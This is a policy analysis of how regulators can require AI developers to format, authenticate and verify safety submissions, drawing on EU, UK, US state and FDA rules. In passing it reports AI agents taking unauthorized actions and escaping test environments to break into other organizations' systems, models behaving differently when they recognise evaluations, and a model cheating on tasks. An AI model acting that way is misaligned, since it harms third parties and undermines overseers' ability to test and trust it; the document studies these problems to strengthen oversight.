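# Verification and Authentication Duties for the Safety Information AI Developers Give Regulators

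## What developers tell regulators, and the four ways it can go wrong

A verification duty requires a company to show that what it has told a regulator is true. An authentication duty requires it to show that a document it gives the regulator comes from the source the company names and that nobody has changed it since. Financial regulators have long had the power to impose both. These duties now matter for AI because governments have begun to regulate the most capable models, and most of what a regulator knows about such a model comes from its developer, the company that trained it (the EU AI Act says "provider"). A submission is any document, data or answer that a developer gives a regulator.

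### What counts as safety information

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network and that training repeatedly adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints of the same model can differ considerably in ability, so a reader can learn little from a test result without knowing which checkpoint the developer tested.

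Safety information includes training records, which are the logs, data inventories, code versions and computing records that the developer keeps during a training run. It also includes the results of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are sets of hard multiple-choice questions or programming problems, while others check for a particular dangerous skill, such as helping with a cyberattack. The developer uses these results, and its own view of who might misuse the model, to write a risk assessment, which sets out how much harm the model could do and whether the safeguards are good enough.

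Incident reports describe what actually went wrong. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports published in July 2026 by two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Each described AI agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests. The Institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

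Developers use some important models only inside the company, including for AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose what these models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply, and who in the company is responsible for them.

### Three routes to the regulator

The first way developers inform regulators is by publishing system cards, which describe how they trained and tested a model, and safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as models improve. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A regulator who relies on these documents sees only what the public sees, and the developer decides what to leave out, sometimes for a decent reason. Criminals and hostile states already misuse AI systems, and *Frontier AI Auditing*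 (2026) points out that developers may publish less about some risks so that nobody can use the details to break a safeguard.

The second route is regular reporting, in which the law sets in advance what the developer must send and when, either on a schedule or after an event such as an incident. New York's frontier AI statute, for example, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. Many AI rules require a risk assessment but not a report of its results. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the assessor to share the result with a named authority, and 65 percent expressly do not. Nearly half of the provisions make a public authority the assessor, so the lack of a duty to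 share matters little for them, but under the rest a company can keep its analysis to itself.

Voluntary promises fill this gap poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework on what happens if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Even then, the company only "aims" to share relevant information with government, and that information "may" include evaluation results and mitigation plans. The reviewers called the wording fairly vague and gave the passage half marks, which seems too lenient.

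The third route is an answer to a regulator's request. The official explanatory notes to the UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which governs banks, insurers and other financial firms, describe how this works alongside the other compulsory route. Rules require firms to provide information routinely, and a separate power lets the regulator demand more on an ad hoc basis. The EU AI Act also lets the European Commission request information from developers. A request can target the exact point in doubt, but the regulator has to know enough to ask.

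### Why the regulator starts behind

The developer holds nearly everything a regulator would need to check its answers. It has the model's weights, which it guards closely because anyone who copied them would have the model. It also owns or rents the computing power to run the model. Its servers hold the test tasks, the code that grades them, and the settings that fix how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use. The training records are also in the developer's systems, and often nowhere else. A regulator can check a bank's account of a loan against the borrower's copy of the contract, but a training run has no counterparty with its own copy of the records.

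Bengio and colleagues describe an information asymmetry in which developers know what is in the training data, what safety problems came up and how internal evaluations turned out, but leave much of this undisclosed. When a developer uses a model only in-house, the regulator may not know there is anything to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem: a regulator needs to know how much computing power a training run used, or what a system can do, to establish that the law covers the system, but it has no authority to compel that information until it has done so.

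New York's disclosure statement removes part of the circularity by requiring developers to identify themselves. California's statute has no equivalent, so the regulator has to find out which developers the law covers. Whistleblowers can help, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* cautions that their help is limited because an employee has to notice the problem, understand that it matters legally, and accept a risk to their career despite the law's protection.

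### One number, four faults

In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised not to release a model that can solve 15% or more of a set of 200 hazardous-biology tasks. It runs the evaluation and reports to the regulator that the model solved 28 tasks, or 14%, two fewer than the 30 that would block release. The result comes from a developer that wants to release the model.

The submission may be altered, so that the regulator receives a different document from the one the test produced. For example, the test log might record 34 solved tasks, or 17%, and someone might edit the file before sending it. Alteration can also happen without fraud, as when a script overwrites a results file or an employee attaches the log of last month's checkpoint by mistake.

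The record may also be false from the start. For example, a bug in the grading code could mark a dozen of the model's 40 correct answers as failures. The regulator would then receive the original, unaltered record from the right people, but the number in it would be wrong.

Or the submission may be incomplete, which means it leaves out something that would change its meaning. Suppose the developer ran the evaluation five times but reported only the run in which the model solved 28 tasks. In the other four runs, it solved between 31 and 37. Every statement in the submission is true, but the omission makes the model look less capable than the full results show.

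The fourth fault is an invalid test, one that does not measure the property people take it to measure. This fault is the hardest to see because the count is right, the log is original and the developer has listed every run. The tasks might ask for textbook facts when the danger lies in coaching a beginner through laboratory work. Or the model might have had one attempt at each task and no tools, when a determined user would give it tools and several attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that the validity of AI tests is often difficult to judge, and that models increasingly identify certain tasks as evaluations and behave differently than they would on similar tasks in real use. The regulator then has an accurate figure of 14% but can learn very little from it about the hazard.

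The last two faults can look alike, but they differ in what the developer told the regulator. If the developer allowed the model only one attempt per task and did not disclose this, the submission is incomplete. Disclosing the limit may make the submission complete, but the test is still weak.

### Three duties

Regulators can answer these faults with three kinds of duty. A form requirement makes the developer supply information in the content, structure or file format that the regulator sets. For example, the regulator might require the biology result as a table with one row per task and the name of the checkpoint at the top. Authentication means showing who produced a document or file and that nobody has altered it since. The developer might show that the log came off its test server on the day of the run and that every character is unchanged. Verification means showing, by a method the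 regulator accepts, that what a submission says is true. For example, an outside laboratory might run the same checkpoint on the same 200 tasks and also count 28.

Information can easily pass authentication but fail verification, or the reverse. If an employee loses the log and retypes it from memory with the correct total, the new file fails authentication even though the total is right. The log from the faulty grading code is fully authentic, but the results it records are false.

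The clearest statutory statement of the three duties is in section 165 of the UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which concerns financial firms rather than AI. Subsection (5) lets the regulator require information "to be provided in such form as it may reasonably require". Subsection (6) lets it require "any information provided, whether in a document or otherwise, to be verified", or "any document produced to be authenticated", in whatever manner it may reasonably require.

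Authentication applies to documents, which have an origin and can be tampered with, while verification applies to information, including answers a firm gives aloud in a meeting. Neither subsection names a method, so the regulator chooses one, though the word "reasonably" limits its choice. According to the explanatory notes, the firm may have to take whatever reasonable steps the regulator specifies to verify what it has supplied. A separate offence covers false or misleading answers. In a 2014 statement on a related power, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, said it would decide on form, verification and authentication case by case.

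The section covers two of the four faults well, since authentication addresses alteration and verification addresses falsity. It covers incompleteness less well, because subsection (6) applies only to information that the firm has "provided", and the developer did not provide the four missing test runs. A regulator can ask for them under subsection (5) by prescribing a form with a space for every run, but only if it thinks of this beforehand. The section has no obvious place for validity. A developer that verifies a result of 28 out of 200 has confirmed the count, but not whether those 200 tasks were the right ones.

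### How often the law asks for a check

Few laws impose anything like this on AI developers. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that are influential in AI policy but have no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, Korea, India and Brazil. The search therefore excluded China and the United States, along with the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. The paper is a working draft with data as of 30 July 2026.

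The study lists 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, spread over sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six of them, about 4 percent, are in binding law, compared with 22 percent across all four areas of AI governance in the study, so governments have been especially reluctant to legislate on testing. Four of the six impose an evaluation mechanism, and two of those four apply to the model's developer: Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act.

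Even the figure of two is slightly uncertain, because the paper's abstract contradicts its own entry for Korea. The abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The contradiction may arise because the Korean act applies to "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that only deploy a model. It is safer to count the EU as a clear case and Korea as an arguable one.

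Companies usually test their own models. Of the 136 provisions, ninety (about two thirds) provide for self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party, with some overlap because some instruments offer a choice. These figures cover companies that deploy models as well as those that build them, so they do not give the share of developers who assess themselves. They also count sections of text, so a long guidance document can count for more than a short statute. Even with these limits, self-assessment is clearly more common. Schwab and colleagues find that outside examiners, where they are used, come in at certification rather than during development, and that governments have mostly borrowed the idea from financial supervision and data protection.

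Most of the provisions also name a kind of test without setting the benchmark or the failing score. The developer in the example chose its own 200 tasks and 15% limit, which most of these instruments would allow.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. It has no powers comparable to those in section 165, which the UK wrote for its banks.

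## Setting the form in which information must be supplied

If a developer tells a regulator that its model "showed limited ability in hazardous biology", nobody can confirm or refute the claim, because almost any test result would fit it. An outside laboratory can check a report that a named checkpoint solved 28 of 200 set tasks, as in the earlier example. Requirements on form therefore come before authentication and verification, because the regulator needs a definite claim before it can ask the developer to prove it.

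A regulator can list the fields that a developer must fill in, so that any gap is immediately visible. It can also specify the units. A count of arithmetic operations, for example, is a better measure of computing power than hours of chip time, because chips differ in speed. The regulator can ask for raw data instead of a single percentage. The file format also matters, because an official can recalculate a total from a spreadsheet in minutes but has to retype a scanned table first.

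Deadlines are also part of the form, and shorter deadlines mean less complete reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers of frontier models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the developer may amend it later. This is sensible for incidents, but test results are rarely as urgent, so a regulator can usually wait for complete ones.

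### What an evaluation report has to contain

Suppose the form for that biology test has a box for the score but none for the number of attempts. The developer enters 14%, the result of one attempt per task. A user who keeps trying might do better, but the regulator can't tell from the score how much better.

The answer depends on how the model's chance of success varies from task to task. At one extreme, the model always solves the same 28 tasks and never solves the others, so ten attempts still give 14%. At the other extreme, it has a 14% chance on every task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails a task ten times in a row is 0.86^10, or about 22%, so it has about a 78% chance of solving each task at least once. That is roughly 156 of the 200 tasks on average. An intermediate case is a model with a 28% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, which also averages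 14% on one attempt but reaches about 48% with ten.

If a model scores 14% on single attempts, its success rate over ten attempts cannot exceed 78%, however its successes are spread across tasks. If the model's chance on a task is p, ten attempts raise it to 1 - (1 - p)^10, and this curve flattens as p grows. An extra percentage point therefore helps most on tasks the model rarely solves, so an even spread gives the highest total. The high figures matter most when the user can recognize the one good answer among ten, and a beginner in biology may not be able to. Even so, a score of 14% does not show whether the model is just under the limit or, for a user who can try ten times, about five times over it.

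If the developer supplies raw data, such as the number of successes in ten attempts at each task, the regulator can calculate both scores itself.

The 14% also has a margin of error. If the 200 tasks are a sample of those the developer could have set, a 95% confidence interval around 28 successes runs from roughly 10% to 19%. The 15% limit is well inside that range, so this test cannot show whether the model is above or below it.

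The scoring rule can make an even larger difference. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

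METR did not treat its figures as robust, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. A developer could have reported any one of them without the scoring rule and said nothing false. The most useful figure depends on what the regulator wants to know. A regulator asking whether the model can do a long job as instructed should count cheating as failure, but for one worried about what the model might do to get around a restriction, the cheating is itself a finding.

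A report that another laboratory could check would need at least the following.

| What the report states | What the regulator cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint tested, and how it differs from the released model | Whether the result applies to the model people will use |
| Elicitation: the prompts, tools and extra training used to draw out the model's full ability | Whether the model is weak or the developer made little effort |
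| Attempts per task | How far the score would rise if a user kept trying |
| The scoring rule, including for cheating and crashed runs | What counts as a solved task |
| Uncertainty, with the number of tasks and runs | Whether 14% is really below 15% |
| Transcripts: the full record of what the model received and did | Whether the model failed, refused or ran into a broken tool |

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard published by Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga, Samira Nedungadi and colleagues (2025), covers most of this for chemical and biological evaluations. Under STREAM, developers should report which version of the model they tested and how it relates to the released one, how they elicited the model's abilities, how they scored the answers, and how uncertain the result is. Two useful additions to the table are how people perform on the same test and what result would have led the developer to a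 different conclusion about the danger. Developers would find it hard to answer the last point dishonestly if the regulator asked about it before the test.

STREAM is weaker on transcripts. Because it is a standard for public reports, it calls for an example task rather than full records, which in this field could contain instructions that a reader might misuse. A regulator that receives the report in confidence can ask for fuller records.

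### The forms in EU and Illinois law

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what a developer's technical documentation must contain. For every general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks), the documentation must include the architecture, the number of parameters, the type and origin of the training data, the computing power used in training, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria and metrics.

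That wording covers few of the items in the table and omits checkpoints, attempts per task and transcripts. A developer that reported 14%, defined the metric as the share of tasks solved, and described the test's known limitations could fairly argue that it had complied.

The EU Code of Practice fills many of these gaps, but it is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. The Code's Model Documentation Form turns the general duties into fields such as licensing, model version, training method, data sources, computing power and energy. It also sets units and precision for some answers. For example, developers give the energy used in training in megawatt-hours and the number of parameters to at least two significant figures. A signatory completes the form before it puts a model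 on the EU market, keeps it for at least ten years and, on request, supplies it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

For the most capable models, signatories also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before release. This requirement is the closest that EU rules come to the table above. Measure 7.3 of the Code calls for all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare across model versions and settings. It also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

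Five samples can show what the tasks look like, but they are too few to check a score. In the biology example, where the model fails 86% of the time, there is a 47% chance that all five samples show failures. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so for any result this close to a limit.

The EU also has a compulsory template, though it covers training data rather than tests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every developer of a general-purpose model must use it to publish a summary of the model's training content. Under Recital 107 of the Act, reproduced in Sidley's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, this summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets. The template is designed to inform copyright holders, and a regulator could not use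 it to reconstruct a training run.

EU law has detailed layout rules, but they apply at a late stage, when a developer responds to preliminary findings against it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) limits that response to 50 pages and requires at least 12-point type and numbered paragraphs. The EU has not yet specified how developers must lay out their test results.

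Article 14 of the same regulation is more useful for safety information. The European Commission treats an unusable file as not received, so a developer cannot meet a deadline with a file that nobody can open, although the Commission must tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem. The Commission can also set the method and duration of a live data feed. The regulation's application to ordinary information requests could be disputed, because its stated subject is model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines. However, Article 14 refers to documents and information sent to the Commission without limiting them to those two settings.

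Illinois is unusual in directly linking its file format requirement to verification. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Illinois General Assembly requires these summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". A regulator or researcher could use well-designed files to compare every developer's results automatically and detect when a number changes between versions.

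The statute does not define "machine-readable", however, and software can extract text from almost any document. The rule also applies only to summaries. A file containing only the figure 14% is machine-readable but leaves out all the detail in the table above. Another clause lets developers publish the summaries inside a larger document such as a system card. On a literal reading, doing so satisfies the duty to publish but not the duty on format, so an ordinary system card might need an accompanying data file. An official template would remove the doubt. The Illinois agency in charge has express power to prescribe the form of a separate disclosure statement, which covers the developer's identity, owners and similar matters, but the machine-readable rule contains no such power.

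### Asking for what is missing: the requests of August 2026

Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* reported that some US developers began sending safety test results to the Commerce Department in early 2024 under the 1950 Defense Production Act. But the scheme relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The European Commission's *Article 91*, the official online text of that article of the EU's AI Act as amended to July 2026, lets the Commission demand the documentation that a developer has drawn up under the Act, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance, and the developer "shall supply the information requested". In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or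 misleading answers.

Article 91 does not separately address the form of the information, unlike section 165 of the UK's financial services act, so the Commission has to rely on its power to specify "what information is required". That power probably allows it to require a table of results by task, since the table is itself information that the developer can produce from its logs. It is less clear that the Commission could require a particular file type.

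In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the first requests followed later that month.

Sources disagree about the date of the first requests. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while a law-firm note on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week. On the same day, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from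 EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported confirmation from a Commission spokesman. Monday 24 August fits these statements, and Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office. The 29 August date may come from a post Virkkunen published that weekend, mentioned in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The Commission sent two groups of requests. In one, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect them from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. In the other, it asked about copyright and training data. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. In October, Virkkunen said about ten of the companies were asked about safety and about twenty about copyright, according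 to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, though some reports apply the total to the copyright group alone. She also said that the Commission had sent guidance with the requests on how an external evaluation should work. This guidance is a kind of form requirement, and a good one, because developers receive it before they commission the tests.

Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". Article 91 makes a reply compulsory, though the title might suggest that it is optional. Euractiv adds that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying.

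The companies' replies on safety led to more questions. On Friday 6 November, the Commission wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Virkkunen, quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), said the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists further questions about how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

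Part of this trouble comes from the form in which developers report incidents. A regulator that receives one report per incident cannot know whether it has them all unless someone also supplies a total. A periodic return with the number of incidents, the models involved and the countries affected would have answered the Commission's most basic questions in August. But developers can only report what they know. Virkkunen told ECO that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

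As of the latest reports, the requests had not led to a finding or a penalty. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays Bloomberg, says that formal investigations of the two companies could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing both companies' answers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt the Act applies at all, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, while a Commission official argues that it can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. This dispute also matters for the requests themselves, because every request under Article 91 must state its legal basis.

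### Are forms worth the trouble?

Filling in the evaluation table is a real but modest burden for developers, because test software can log the checkpoint, prompts, attempts and scores as it runs, and the developer mostly has to export them. Developers have a stronger objection to duplication, since a company that operates in several places may have to describe the same test in several ways. The Illinois General Assembly partly addresses this by letting developers comply through a designated federal law with equivalent requirements, but it does not extend this option to EU or California rules. Regulators could save companies more work by agreeing on one set of fields than by asking for less information.

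Forms also become outdated quickly. A template written when most evaluations were multiple-choice would have had no field for reporting that an agent cheated, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show what the regulator would have missed. The statute should therefore set the duty and leave the fields to an instrument that is easier to change. The Commission can amend Annex XI without new primary legislation, and it can draft each Article 91 request afresh. But a regulator that keeps changing the questions can't compare this year's model with last year's. A small core of permanent fields, such as checkpoint, attempts and scoring rule, would preserve most of that comparability.

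The most serious worry is that companies will complete the form but tell the regulator very little. Experience with the training-data template supports this worry. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that an AI Office official had complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including through the compulsory summary. By late August, many had published only cursory summaries or none, according to Euractiv. Some of the gaps may be lawful, since developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. But the template did not produce good information by itself, and the Commission had to follow it with formal requests.

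Better form fields would make evasion somewhat harder. Developers can answer "describe your approach to elicitation" with stock phrases, but they have less room to do so if they must give the number of attempts and the exact prompts. A regulator can also require developers to write "not tested" instead of leaving a field blank, so that an omission becomes a statement that someone can later show to be false. However, the developer still supplies every entry. In a November open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and other groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on such self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

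## Authentication: showing where a record came from and that it is unchanged

Authentication shows that a record came from the named source and that nobody has altered it since a stated time. This guards against a developer filling in every field of a regulator's form but sending a different log from the one its test server produced.

An authentic record can still be false, but even then a signature helps the regulator. If the head of safety signs a report that the model solved 28 tasks, knowing that it solved 34, they cannot easily claim later that someone else wrote it.

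Authentication can show only that a record has not changed since it was authenticated. If a developer runs a test in March and authenticates the log in August, anyone with access to the server has had five months to edit it.

### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and logs

A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for any file, from a one-page memo to the weights of a large model. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. A regulator that received the hash in March and the file in August can hash the file and compare the two values. A mismatch shows that the file changed, but not where or why. If the hash arrives with the file, the comparison can't rule out deliberate edits, because whoever edited the file could have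 hashed the edited version.

A digital signature also identifies the source. The signer has two linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it shares. Software hashes the document and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The recipient hashes the document again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if someone altered the document after it was signed, and an impostor without the private key cannot produce a signature that passes. But the developer holds the private key, so it can edit its own log, sign the new version and claim that no other version existed.

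A trusted timestamp exposes a backdated file. The developer sends a hash of the file to an independent service, which adds the date and time and signs the combination without seeing the file. A developer that rewrites its March log in August can get an August timestamp for the new version but not a March one. The timestamp shows only that the file existed by that date, so the developer could have run the test weeks earlier.

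An append-only log can reveal that a whole file has disappeared, which none of the methods above can do, because each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes, inserts or reorders entries, the hashes after that point no longer match. The developer could recalculate the whole chain on its own server in seconds, so an outsider has to hold a recent hash from the end of it. EU law already has a category for such logs, called qualified electronic ledgers. Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) reproduces the rule that an approved outside company must run the ledger, and that the ledger must establish where each record came from, keep the records in order and make any later change immediately detectable. Under a companion article that Better Regulation also reproduces, the order and content of records in a qualified ledger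 are legally presumed to be intact.

### Committing to the biology result

In the biology example, the developer could use a hash to commit to its results on the day of the test. When the run ends, its software puts the 200 transcripts and their marks into one file, hashes the file and sends the hash to the regulator. The regulator learns nothing about hazardous biology from the 64-character hash. If it asks for the file months later, it can hash what it receives and compare the two hashes. If an employee had meanwhile re-marked six successes as failures to lower the total from 34 to 28, the hashes would not match.

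A hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the contents. A file containing only the score would have 201 possible versions, from 0 to 200, so the regulator could quickly hash them all and find the match. Full transcripts are much harder to guess, and the developer can add a long random string to be safe.

Hashing each transcript separately and sending the regulator all 200 hashes is better still. The regulator can then check a random sample of transcripts, so the developer does not have to hand over 200 files of dangerous material. The sample has to be fairly large, though. Suppose someone wrongly marked six successes as failures before the software calculated the hashes, and a careful reader would spot any of the six. A sample of five transcripts, the minimum in the EU Code of Practice, would include at least one of the six about 14% of the time, and a sample of sixty would include at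 least one about 89% of the time.

The commitment does not show what happened before the record was hashed. If a bug in the grading code produced the wrong marks, the record would still match its hash. The log might name a checkpoint that the developer never loaded, or the developer might have run the test five times and sent the hash of the best-looking run. A regulator that writes its own tasks can shorten the period for tampering by releasing them only when the test starts and requiring the hash as soon as it ends. A developer would have difficulty forging 200 convincing transcripts in a few hours but could easily change six marks in that time.

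### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires documents to be sent digitally, each with at least one "Qualified Electronic Signature". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) defines this as an advanced electronic signature created with a qualified device and based on a qualified certificate. An advanced signature identifies the signer, remains under the signer's control and reveals any later change to the document. The certificate, which only an approved company can issue, links the signature to a particular person. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

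If the Commission cannot check that a signature is valid, it treats the document as not received, as it does with an unusable file. This could be serious for a company near a deadline, since the Commission may ignore late observations. In both cases, though, the sender gets a chance to fix the problem, so an expired certificate should not keep a company from presenting its defence.

The signer is always a human being, and a valid signature does not show that this person is authorized to speak for the developer. Article 7(6) addresses this by requiring written proof that the people who submit the information have authority to act for the developer.

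Article 7(6) covers only a developer's written observations on preliminary findings, which come before a possible fine. Article 14 covers documents sent between developers and the Commission in either direction, so a developer can also check that a demand for access to its model came from the Commission. Article 14 clearly applies when the Commission evaluates a model or pursues a fine, but whether it applies to ordinary information requests under Article 91 is disputed, as described earlier. The signature rule refers only to documents sent digitally, so a live data feed may not need a signature. Neither would paper documents, which Article 14 allows developers to send by registered mail or deliver by hand in exceptional circumstances.

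These rules authenticate the document the developer sends, but they apply too late to protect the record behind it. If the developer signs its March log in August, the signature can reveal only changes made after the signing. The regulation does not require a hash on the day of the test, a timestamp or an append-only log. Section 165 of the UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* is more flexible because it lets the regulator choose the method, and the regulator could ask for all three. But it applies to documents a firm produces on request, so a UK regulator would also tend to act after the record was made, unless it had told the firm in advance what to preserve.

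### Protecting records from the start

Drug companies in the United States have worked under stricter rules since 1997. *21 CFR Part 11* (2024), the Food and Drug Administration's regulation on electronic records, applies from the moment a company creates a required record. The company must limit access to authorized people and keep a computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A correction must not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record, and the agency can inspect both the trail and the computer system.

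The signature rules also demand more than Article 14 in one useful way. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. The company must also link the signature to the record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. Under Article 14, an AI developer's lawyer could sign an evaluation log for the European Commission without having read it, and the signature would not show whether the lawyer was vouching for the contents or just sending the file.

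Two cases illustrate why regulators want these controls, although FDA brought both under other rules. *Fareva Amboise* (2026), a warning letter to a French drug factory, describes machines that count airborne particles where workers fill sterile products. Inspectors found that operators could change the machines' dates and alarm limits without restriction. The machines' memory held several counts above the limit that were missing from the batch records. Staff had repeated the measurements and kept only the results that passed. The inspectors could discover this because the machines still held the original data. A factory that had cleared the memory would have appeared more compliant.

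In the other case, according to FDA's *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024), a contractor deleted electronic test data and its audit trails for all 47 people in a clinical trial two days after the agency announced an inspection of a trial site. The company said that the contractor had not consulted it, and that it had recovered everything except eleven tests from a backup. The agency replied that without the original data and audit trails it could not verify that the results were accurate and complete. An append-only log with an outside copy of the latest hash would have exposed a secret deletion but could not have restored the data. Developers therefore also need backups that the people running the tests cannot erase.

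AI developers could adopt most of this cheaply, because their evaluations already run on software that writes logs. The weak point would be access control, since the engineers who run the tests may also administer the servers. If developers sent each day's final hash to the regulator, even an administrator could not rewrite the log afterwards without being detected.

### Is the deployed model the one the developer tested?

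An authentic log of the biology test is of little use if the developer tested one model and released another. Weights are files, so the developer can hash the checkpoint before the test and hash the released weights later. If the hashes match, the weights are identical. The developer can also sign a list of the hashes of all the model's files, which is called model signing, so anyone who downloads the model can confirm it is the one the developer published.

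This works well for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, the outsider sends prompts and gets text back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The regulator then has to trust the developer's report of which weights file those servers loaded, unless a chip can provide a signed statement about it.

Published information does not currently establish that the model a developer offers is the one it evaluated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that offer their models through an interface. All nine dated or numbered their model versions, and seven published quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic named a fixed version as the one it had evaluated, but some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest across several internal versions. No developer gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering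 their requests was the one in the safety report. One rater scored the companies from public information, so the study provides little evidence about what a regulator could learn in confidence.

A model's name does not reliably identify it. Abraham and Bucknall found that "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models over nineteen months. They also found that one hosting company, Replicate, labels each version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. They treat this as proof that a label can be permanently tied to a specific version. That seems right, though remote users still rely on Replicate to run the version on the label.

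### Why a simple match fails

Even a perfect check on the weights would not show whether the public is using the system that the developer tested, because the system's behavior also depends on its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and on any classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers). A hash of the weights would not reveal a change to either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates modified the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

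Changing a model's numerical precision causes the opposite problem. To save memory, a company can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which is called quantization and rounds almost every number in the file. The model may behave much as before, but the hash is completely different.

| Change after the test | Does the hash of the weights change? | Does behavior change? |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | No | Anywhere from slightly to drastically |
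| Weaker safety classifier | No | Yes, for the requests it used to block |
| Lower numerical precision | Yes | Often slightly, sometimes more |
| Same weights in a new file format | Yes | No |
| Further training | Yes | Anywhere from slightly to drastically |

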